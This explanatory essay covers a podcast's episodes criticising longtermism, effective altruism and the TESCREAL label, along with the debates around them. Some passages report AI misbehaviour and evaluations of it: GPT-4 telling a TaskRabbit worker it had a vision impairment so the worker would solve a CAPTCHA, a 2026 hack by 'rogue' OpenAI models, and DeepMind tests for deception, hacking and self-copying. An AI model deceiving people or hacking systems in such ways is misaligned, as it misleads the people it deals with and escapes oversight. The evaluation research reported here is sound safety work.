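# Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 on Longtermism, Effective Altruism and TESCREAL

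## The podcast and its episodes on existential risk

*Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* is a livestream and podcast about artificial intelligence. In each episode, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna pick a text or video they consider hype, which they call the artifact, then read it aloud and criticize it with jokes. They have made close to ninety episodes since August 2022, most of them about AI in places such as schools, hospitals and newsrooms. In a smaller group of episodes, they criticize the idea that AI could end humanity, along with two schools of thought they see behind it, longtermism and effective altruism.

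Bender is a professor at the University of Washington who works on getting computers to deal with language. In a March 2026 interview with 404 Media, *The Marketing Tricks of "Artificial Intelligence"*, she dates her campaign against hype to about 2019, when colleagues began to say that language models understand what they read. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Bender is best known for a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, written with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. They argued that a language model strings words together by statistical pattern, with no reference to meaning. Much of the show rests on that premise, because if a language model understands nothing and wants nothing, it is a mistake to worry about what it wants.

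Hanna's background is in the study of protest. For her dissertation she built a small language model that picked out features of protests from newspaper reports, and she grew worried that the same kind of tool could identify activists. She is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded in 2021. Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. According to the show, Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination at work, but Google has said that she resigned. DAIR says it is rooted in the belief that AI "is not inevitable" and that its harms are preventable. It helped pay for the podcast's first producer, and Gebru is one of the two people who coined the acronym TESCREAL, so the show comes from an institute with a side in this dispute.

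In a birthday post in their newsletter, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* (2024), the hosts credit Mitchell with the podcast's format. In an April 2022 group chat about how to rebut a bad talk on video, Mitchell suggested the approach of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy in which a man and his robots heckle terrible films. Bender had never seen the show. That August, a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, published a blog post so long that Bender did not want to answer it in writing. She and Hanna instead read it on a livestream, which took three sessions.

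An episode now runs for about an hour. The hosts spend most of it on the artifact and the last few minutes on "Fresh AI Hell", a quick round of news items that Hanna often introduces with an improvised song or skit. A few times a year they devote a whole episode to Fresh AI Hell and cover 25 to 30 items. DAIR streams the show on Twitch, where the hosts read out viewers' comments, and the podcast version follows about one to six weeks later. Sometimes the hosts are joined by a guest who knows the field under discussion.

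### Ridicule instead of debate

The hosts call their method "ridicule as praxis", a phrase that Hanna coined and that they used in the title of their third-anniversary episode in September 2025. They explained their reasons to 404 Media. Hanna said that reading this material every week is depressing, and that laughing at it with other people makes it bearable. She also thinks that powerful people get away with absurd claims because audiences assume they are clever, and that a joke counters this better than a polite reply. Bender said that viewers often tell her they had thought they were the only doubters. In her view, openly making fun of a claim shows people that they can firmly reject it, and others then join in. When a student asked her how to refuse AI without being a stick in the mud, she answered that one should be a stick in the mud.

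The podcast's hosts refuse to begin their criticism of AI by granting that the technology is impressive, as other critics often do. In *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, the journalist Justin Hendrix (2023) asked about reactions to the show, and Hanna replied that the technology already has "legions of celebrators" and that she need not join them before she criticizes it. In *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025), on the radio program This Is Hell!, the hosts compared their work to pointing out that the emperor has no clothes.

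In March 2025 Bender publicly debated Sébastien Bubeck, an AI researcher, over whether language models understand. But on the show itself nobody argues the other side, and this works better for some claims than others. Hanna's favorite example is the claim that space is a great place for data centers because it is cold. A joke is enough to refute it, because a vacuum is an excellent insulator and the heat would have trouble getting out. Forecasts are harder to refute this way. If someone puts the chance of a disaster at 5%, laughing at it doesn't show whether the right number is 5% or zero, and someone there to defend the forecast might have had an answer.

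### Longtermism, TESCREAL and criti-hype

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The researcher Daniel Filan, who interviews people working on AI risk for his podcast, describes an existential catastrophe as one "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". A permanent tyranny could therefore count even if everyone survived.

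Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund ways of doing the most good. Its early followers gave mostly to causes such as malaria nets, where a donor can estimate the cost of saving a life. Longtermism developed within the movement. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then, and many of them conclude that preventing extinction should be among the highest priorities.

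TESCREAL is an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made for seven movements which they regard as one bundle:

- Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging.
- Extropianism, a libertarian and very optimistic branch of transhumanism that took shape in California around 1990.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that machines smarter than humans will soon set off runaway change, and that people should work to bring this about safely.
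- Cosmism, in its modern form a hope that humans will merge with their machines and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism, here the community around the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and have worried about AI for longer than almost anyone.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans at most of them. People who call themselves effective accelerationists want to reach both as fast as possible, despite warnings about existential risk.

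Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and inflates a technology's own sales claims. The hosts linked his essay in the notes to their fifth episode, and it explains why they treat warnings of doom as hype. Someone who says that a chatbot may soon outwit humanity is also saying that it is astonishingly powerful, which is what its maker would like investors to believe. That is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show whether the claim is false. Tobacco companies would have had no trouble selling a cigarette that critics called dangerously strong, even if the critics were right.

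### The arithmetic of future lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the longtermist sum in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a hundred years, the number of lives still to come is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

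Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the two gives

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million lives saved on average. By this reckoning, a barely perceptible dent in the risk beats almost any charity that helps people now.

Bostrom's cautious estimate was 10¹⁶ future lives. If humans settle other star systems and minds can run on computers, he put the total at 10⁵⁴ years of experience or more, equal to about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he reached 10⁵⁸ lives using different assumptions. The podcast has given the figure as 10⁵⁴ in one episode, 10⁵⁷ in another and 10⁵⁸ in a third. The first matches Bostrom's count of years, not lives. These differences matter less than they seem to, because his argument already works with 10¹⁶ lives.

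The argument depends on whether one accepts multiplying the number of future lives by a tiny change in the odds of extinction. Many philosophers deny that a person who never comes into existence has lost anything, so they would not count most of the 10¹⁶ lives. Others accept that future people count but object to relying on such a tiny probability. Nobody can measure a change of one in a hundred million in the odds of extinction, and always multiplying favors whoever claims the largest future population.

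The 10⁵⁸ figure is also less central to the fear of AI than the hosts and their targets sometimes make it seem. About eight billion people are alive today. If AI had even a one percent chance of killing them all, removing that chance would save 80 million of them on average, without counting future generations or minds on computers. A person can therefore reject longtermism entirely and still have to ask whether AI could do such a thing, which is a question about machines that ridiculing 10⁵⁸ doesn't answer.

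### Which episodes deal with existential risk

In twelve episodes recorded up to 16 November 2026, the main artifact comes from the TESCREAL movements or concerns AI escaping human control, or the hosts and guests use their reading of it to attack TESCREAL ideas. The count excludes episodes that raise the subject only in a single Fresh AI Hell item, such as a jab at an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. The 16 November episode was the newest on the show's page in early December.

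DAIR's page summarizes the episodes but doesn't date them. The recording dates come from the *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* feed and from the episode list on Buzzsprout, the service that hosts the podcast.

| No. | Recorded | Guest | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 November 2022 | none | The Future Fund's essay contest on AI |
| 11 | 7 April 2023 | none | Documents on OpenAI's GPT-4; an open letter asking for a pause in AI development |
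| 15 | 11 August 2023 | none | A White House press release on AI companies' voluntary commitments |
| 22 | 18 December 2023 | Justin Hendrix | Hearings on AI in the US Congress |
| 30 | 1 April 2024 | Timnit Gebru, hosting in Bender's place | Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| 33 | 20 May 2024 | Margaret Mitchell, hosting with Bender | A survey of AI deception in the journal *Patterns* |
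| 36 | 24 June 2024 | Ali Alkhatib | A Google DeepMind paper on testing for dangerous capabilities |
| 56 | 21 April 2025 | none | *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future |
| 69 | 8 December 2025 | none | A new definition of AGI |
| 78 | 4 May 2026 | Nathalie Maréchal | Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" |
| 83 | 3 August 2026 | none | Articles on an OpenAI hacking incident and on the "singularity"; an op-ed by William MacAskill |
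| 89 | 16 November 2026 | none | An article on Democrats and AI safety; an Anthropic blog post |

The notes for the last two episodes don't include episode numbers, so 83 and 89 come from counting forward from episode 80. By this count, about one in seven numbered episodes deals with existential risk.

Neither Torres, who co-coined the term TESCREAL, nor anyone known for arguing that AI might end humanity appears as a guest in any of the lists. People known for that argument appear only as writers of artifacts or as figures in them.

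Episodes 15 and 22 are borderline examples of episodes on existential risk. According to the show notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, an online catalogue, the hosts objected in episode 15 that the White House commitments covered only some models and only some "over-hyped kinds of harms". In episode 22, they and Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, complained about lawmakers' fixation on "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. They wanted Congress to pass overdue data privacy laws.

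### Deception, dangerous capabilities and a real break-in

In May 2024, Bender and Mitchell criticized a survey of cases in which AI systems had deceived people. The episode's notes dismiss the idea of models that learn to lie for their own ends as science fiction. The survey defined deception more narrowly, as a systematic tendency to produce false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system itself believes anything. This includes a program that bluffs in a board game. People who dislike talk of machine minds will think the word "deception" badly chosen, but they can still want to know how often the behavior occurs.

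A month later, in *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), Bender and the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib read a paper in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models' ability to persuade and deceive, hack, spread copies of themselves and reason about themselves. The company reported early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Bender and Alkhatib mocked the paper for skipping peer review and for scoring the results with rows of filled-in dots. They also laughed at a test in which the model tried to talk a person into giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Alkhatib thought that treating a charitable gift as a threat showed strange politics. But the test measured whether the model could get someone to part with money, and a charity is a decent stand-in when researchers cannot ethically let a model defraud their volunteers.

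Their more serious complaint was about a sentence in which the DeepMind team set aside "highly contextualized misuse scenarios", such as particular groups spreading disinformation on social media. Alkhatib likened this to a surgeon who dislikes bodily fluids. He had been reading about deadly heat in Delhi and Mecca while AI's demand for electricity rose, and he thought a paper on global harm from AI should address that. This is the distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI does now. It has some force here, because the researchers did choose what to leave out, but it does not show that the risks they included were imaginary.

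Bender thought they were. To her, a program that models which words tend to follow which cannot have "abilities" such as hacking. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its products had caused a security incident, which the *Wall Street Journal* described in a headline as a hack by "rogue" OpenAI models. Whether or not the models understood anything, they were able to hack, which was one of the four abilities DeepMind had been testing for.

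Bender and Hanna, the hosts of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, discussed the hack on 3 August. In their notes, they put "cyber incident" in quotation marks and promised to tear up claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". They read press coverage of the hack, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that the singularity has begun, and an op-ed by MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, on whether AI could be conscious. These topics fit together awkwardly. Altman's remark is the sort of grand claim the show exists to deflate, but the possibility of machine consciousness is an open philosophical question. The hack required neither a singularity nor consciousness, since a program with no inner life can still break into someone else's computers.

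## The Future Fund contest and the pause letter, 2022 to 2023

On 23 September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for essays on the future of AI. The fund gave to longtermist causes, and AI was one of its top priorities. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, wrote in the announcement that the worry about AI could be "a misguided sideshow", that it could deserve even more attention, or that the fund could be working on the wrong parts of the problem. He and his colleagues strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and the answer would change how they gave out hundreds of millions of dollars.

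The largest prizes were for essays that moved the fund's estimates a long way in either direction:

| Proposition | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
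| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

AGI here roughly meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The percentages were Beckstead's own. He gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but it must lie between his 20% and 60% figures. Multiplying that range by his 15% gives an overall chance of 3% to 9% for a catastrophe from AGI built by then.

The fund's staff would judge the entries. A panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, would then look for deserving essays that the staff had passed over. If the panel thought the staff had wrongly denied an essay one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay $200,000 or more for it, for up to one essay on each of the three propositions. Beckstead explained that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would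 admit it was a mistake. He conceded that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions, but said he wanted them as a kind of lay jury.

### Objections to the prize

Bender and Hanna read the announcement aloud on 9 November 2022, in *Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund* (2022). Bender offered to bet that the money would go to an essay arguing for even more focus on AI.

They first discussed the premise that AI is the development most likely to change this century. Bender named other candidates, including climate change, failing democracies, inequality and pandemics. Hanna responded to the hope that AI could help end global poverty by saying that poverty persists for lack of political will, and Bender added that AI makes it worse by concentrating money and power. They made an exception for protein folding, where scientists had a well-defined problem and a carefully built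 data set. Bender worried that promises of a machine to end all disease make such modest, useful work look dull.

The fund had named two dangers. One was that a few people with advanced AI could gain enormous power, which both hosts thought was already happening. The other was loss of control, and Bender answered that nobody has to build such AI. This is an odd rebuttal, because many people who fear AI agree with her. Four months later, some of them asked the companies to stop, and Bender also objected to that request.

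The hosts were angriest about the numbers. Hanna pointed to a passage where Beckstead asks whether his probabilities rest on detailed published models and answers that they are only what he would consider fair betting odds. She called that a gut feeling, and thought it unjust to direct millions of dollars by it when hunger and racial disparities in policing are problems people can measure. She is right that the figures had little support. Betting odds are also a strange standard for human extinction, since nobody could collect on the bet. But a funder who doesn't state a probability still has to decide how much to spend, and Beckstead's 15% at least gave his critics a specific estimate to dispute.

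Hanna also had a statistical complaint. She wanted to know how much more likely extinction is with AGI than without it, given climate change and other risks. The fund's question already accounted for this because it covered only catastrophes from losing control of AGI, which can't happen without AGI.

Hanna compared the superforecasters to a panel of Nate Silvers, after the election forecaster who she thought had failed spectacularly in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning that year, and events with that probability happen often. Bender made a better objection, which was that she doubted forecasting is a single skill that works on any subject. She would rather ask people who know the field in question.

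She also disliked paying people through prizes, because only those who can afford to work for nothing can enter, and most people living with the worst problems can't. The small print supports her objection, since the fund's staff did not plan to read every entry, relied partly on people they trusted to point out the good ones, and would not explain their decisions. An outsider with no friends in effective altruism had reason to expect that nobody would read their essay.

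### FTX's collapse and a second contest

Neither host mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried during the stream. FTX, his exchange, had stopped customers' withdrawals the day before, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The hosts recorded a new introduction for the podcast version, where they call FTX "now-notorious" and point out that they had found plenty to criticize before it fell. That introduction and Bankman-Fried's name in the title make the episode seem more prophetic than the conversation was.

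Within days, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Anyone who had already written an essay had worked for nothing, as Bender had complained they would, though she had not foreseen the reason.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder close to effective altruism, started a similar contest in March 2023. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners, who received between $25,000 and $50,000 each. Bender would have lost her bet there, because at least four of the six argued that the danger was smaller, or AGI further off, than many in the field feared. Their titles included "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe".

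Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the AI experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters, whom the hosts had mocked as crystal-ball gazers, were therefore closer to the hosts' opinion than the AI experts were.

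### GPT-4 and the definition of intelligence

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and three documents followed in quick succession. Bender and Hanna went through them on 7 April in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023) and advised checking the footnotes in all three.

They started with OpenAI's safety report, the "system card", and their criticisms of it did not depend on any view about existential risk. The name recalls the model cards that Mitchell, Gebru and others had devised at Google, where Hanna worked with them. A model card describes a system's training data and breaks down how well the system works for different groups. OpenAI's system card described no training data, and by Hanna's rough count about 70 of its 100 or so citations were to OpenAI's own work. It gave privacy two paragraphs, although the research it cited there had shown that people can extract personal information from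 language models. Hanna found in the appendix that the version OpenAI released would still write an antisemitic sentence and a formula for attractiveness based on race and gender when asked. Bender wanted the law to hold OpenAI responsible for its model's output.

Bender called the tests of whether GPT-4 could "go rogue" the most ridiculous criti-hype in the document. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had run them. In the example that reached the newspapers, GPT-4 asks a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, GPT-4 claims to have a vision impairment. Hanna concluded that this never happened because OpenAI had called it an "illustrative example", but OpenAI was describing a task that the testers had carried out. Bender had good reason to ask what the testers had typed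 in and who had passed on the messages, since OpenAI didn't explain. But the 2026 hack makes it hard to call the tests themselves ridiculous.

A 154-page paper by Sébastien Bubeck, whom Bender would debate two years later, and his colleagues at Microsoft came next. They gave GPT-4 a wide variety of tasks and saw "sparks" of AGI in the results. Bender's main objection was that the paper lacked construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam may give some evidence of whether a person is ready to practice law, but nobody had shown that it does the same for a language model, which might pass for quite different reasons.

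She then traced the paper's definition of intelligence to a 1997 editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which reprinted a statement that 52 researchers had signed in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994. The statement followed the uproar over *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked race, IQ and social standing. Bender hoped at first to find psychologists disowning the book, but the signatories insisted that IQ tests are not biased against Black Americans, and that Black and Hispanic people score lower on average than white people.

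Bubeck's team was careless to present this as a neutral account of the science. They used it, though, for a list of abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Whether GPT-4 can plan has nothing to do with average IQ scores, and a person can use the list while rejecting everything the signatories wrote about race. Bender's much broader claim that "if you scratch an AI practitioner, you find a racist" needs far more support than one bad citation.

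Her point about validity has better support. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that anyone who defines intelligence is also judging which abilities are worth having, and they recall an old complaint that intelligence tests measure only whatever intelligence tests measure. They also warn that skeptics risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is. The Future Fund's definition, for example, depends on what work a machine can do for $25 an hour, so it would still be usable even if IQ were worthless, though it includes its own value judgment that paid work is what counts.

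### The pause letter

The third document was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the institute counted more than 30,000 signatures by September.

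Bender and Hanna again turned to the footnotes. The institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to support a sentence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender, who co-wrote that paper, protested that it was about language models and had nothing to do with any such intelligence. The institute cited Bubeck's paper and a technical report from OpenAI for the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive at general tasks. The hosts called the letter criti-hype because its evidence that AI had become alarmingly capable came from OpenAI, which sells GPT-4, and from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

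Hanna also told journalists to ask who gets rich from such warnings, and named Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman had not signed. Musk is a better example, because he started a rival AI company that year and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The letter would also have been strange advertising for OpenAI, because complying with it would have prevented the company from training its next model.

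The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors answered the pause letter on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. As PC Gamer reported, they named the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the institute's proposals but thought that fearmongering overshadowed them, and they wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and labor practices. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

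In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff denied ignoring present harms. They listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among their concerns, pointed to their work on the EU's AI Act, and wrote that the two sets of problems "are not mutually exclusive". The letter partly supports this. One of its four main questions, reprinted in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, was about propaganda, and another was about jobs. On hype, the staff admitted that they might be wrong about AGI but saw no law of nature against it.

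Tegmark's defense of the footnotes was weaker. He told Reuters that citing researchers means only that they endorse the sentence with the citation, but Bender said her paper did not support that sentence.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Mitchell's remark is a version of the distraction claim. Hanna and Bender made the same case in Scientific American in 2023, calling wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat of AI, and human extinction an imagined one. Two political scientists in Zurich cited that article when they set out to test the claim.

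For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes are.

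The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely throughout. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms rose slightly. One result from the second experiment pointed toward distraction, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

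This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. Extinction doesn't seem to move the public much anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilizing them in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

But a person filling in a survey can give two worries top marks, whereas editors have limited front-page space, legislatures have limited time, and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the similar point that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

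*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found little support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the researchers are not neutral, but their examples are easy to check. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit put existential risk first, which the researchers consider natural for an international meeting.

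Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis for evidence about public attention and money. It found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that AI ethics organizations were still getting funding. But searches are a poor substitute for a count of news stories, and interest in AI in general shot up after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Work on present harms could have grown, but less than it otherwise would have. ChatGPT's release also makes it hard to show that talk of extinction brought in investors. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT itself is the simpler explanation.

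The claim is easiest to believe about charitable money, which Hanna was angry about in 2022, but even there it depends on what donors would have done instead. If Beckstead had decided that AI was a minor concern, the Future Fund might well have spent the money on preventing pandemics rather than wrongful arrests.

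## Timnit Gebru, TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics, 2024 to 2025

Timnit Gebru's objection to TESCREAL also began with charitable money. On 1 April 2024, standing in for Bender on the podcast, she opened with an April Fools' joke that DAIR was "going all in on AI safety", which she could barely get out. She told Hanna that she had been around effective altruists for years and had mostly tried to get away from them, until their money seemed to be driving the whole field of AI.

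The artifact was "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen wants AI built as fast as possible and has no patience with people who fear it. Gebru and Hanna wanted to show that he nevertheless belongs to the same ideological family as the people who fear it.

### Where the acronym came from

Gebru said that the pursuit of AGI gave her "eugenics vibes", so she set out to write a paper about it with Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist. Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they came across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and attacked it in one of their first papers, before joining the movements they now criticize.

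The draft became unwieldy because Gebru and Torres had to keep reminding readers who believed what. Sam Altman, for example, had been close to effective altruism but also talked about the cosmos. Torres suggested defining the whole cluster of movements first, came up with the acronym TESCREAL, and told Gebru she could veto it because it was so strange. She kept it because many of the people she had in mind don't belong squarely to one movement but are always close to several.

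According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" while Torres was editing a series for the site called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century". So they suspected eugenics before they listed the seven movements, and they chose them with a conclusion already in mind, though that doesn't make the list wrong.

### Matching the manifesto to the movements

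Gebru's strongest comparison was between Andreessen's views and extropianism. She thought his love of endless growth sounded exactly like the extropians of the 1990s, and wondered whether effective accelerationists would have chosen a new name if they had known about them. The extropians' published principles included "boundless expansion", "intelligent technology" and "spontaneous order". The last is a favorite idea of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who is on Andreessen's list of "patron saints". Gebru also connected Andreessen's promise that our descendants will live in the stars to cosmism, and that comparison is fair too.

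The hosts were less convincing on a passage about population. Andreessen writes that developed societies are losing people "all over the world, across cultures". This reminded Gebru of pronatalists, who want people to have more children. She counts them as part of the TESCREAL bundle, although the acronym has no letter for them. Hanna took "developed" to mean white, and both hosts associated the passage with the great replacement theory, a racist conspiracy theory about immigrants displacing white people. But South Korea, Japan and China have some of the lowest birth rates in the world. Some pronatalists may well have racist motives, but this passage is poor evidence that Andreessen does.

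Andreessen also writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Hanna called this very longtermist, and Gebru took it to mean that keeping future digital people from existing is murder. Hanna corrected her, saying Andreessen meant people who might die soon because somebody held back a useful tool, such as one that could help fix climate change. Gebru called the two arguments cousins.

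The two views are related but recommend opposite things. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Anyone who accepts that calculation can wait a very long time for AI if waiting makes it safer, whereas Andreessen thinks every delay kills people.

Some of the hosts' best criticisms didn't need the TESCREAL acronym. Andreessen credits free markets with progress, but Hanna pointed out that public money paid for the early internet. Andreessen also falsely claims that people invented the internet to solve loneliness, and Hanna added that Americans seem to have fewer close friends than they did decades ago. He ends an argument that innovation is inherently philanthropic with "QED", as if he had proved it.

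### From eugenics to AGI

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a human population by controlling who has children. In the twentieth century this often meant force, and California alone sterilized about 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979. Gebru's argument runs from there to AI in four steps:

1. Transhumanism descends from Anglo-American eugenics and shares its aim of making superior people.
2. The later movements in the bundle took over much of transhumanism's outlook, along with many of its people and donors.
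3. Those movements made AGI a goal and helped to pay for it.
4. AGI therefore carries eugenic values, and those who fear it and those who want it faster are having a family quarrel.

On the podcast, Gebru mostly asserted the link to eugenics. She called transhumanists "direct descendants" of the eugenicists and said they were more radical because they hope to create a species beyond humans. The evidence is in "The TESCREAL bundle", a paper she and Torres published in the journal *First Monday* the same month. DAIR's introduction to the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, presents it as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

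Gebru and Torres cite Julian Huxley as evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics. Huxley, a biologist, popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, so Huxley is stronger evidence of a link between eugenics and the name than of a link to the people who adopted it thirty years later. Gebru and Torres connect the later movement to eugenics by distinguishing two waves of eugenics, according to a summary of their work in Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first wave tried to change who had children, while the second relies on newer technology, such as genetic engineering, and usually leaves the choice to parents.

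Gebru and Torres have better evidence that the movements share people. Bostrom wrote on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community and became the best-known voice warning of AI doom. In a 1996 message there, Bostrom wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologized in 2023 and said that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. Even with the apology, the message is evidence of racism near the origins of longtermism that is more recent than Huxley.

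People who feared AGI also helped to finance the companies trying to build it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on existential risk, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried put about $500 million into Anthropic.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument in *First Monday* that the episode hardly touched. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they argue that engineers cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety, as they can a system built for a specific use. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. This argument does not depend on Huxley or the history of eugenics.

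### Does ancestry discredit an idea?

Hanna complained in the Andreessen episode that techno-optimists look at average improvements and have no concept of variance. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, introduced that term in 1918. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also pioneered the study of correlation. These origins don't weaken Hanna's point about averages, and a sociologist could not do much quantitative work without the methods that eugenicists invented.

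Critics can also be linked to embarrassing predecessors. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric about utopian cults to early and mid-twentieth-century theological disputes over determinism and the coming of a Christian golden age. That may be right, but it wouldn't show whether AGI is dangerous.

Gebru and Torres answer that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the early eugenicists remain common in the movement to build AGI, and that its products harm marginalized people and concentrate power. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed, 2026) takes up this argument and adds that the humanity these movements promise to save does not really include Black people. This is a better argument than one from ancestry because evidence could show it to be wrong, such as evidence about who loses when companies deploy AI or what people in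 these movements believe today. Bostrom's 1996 message is relevant to what they believe, but one man's message can't establish how common such views are now.

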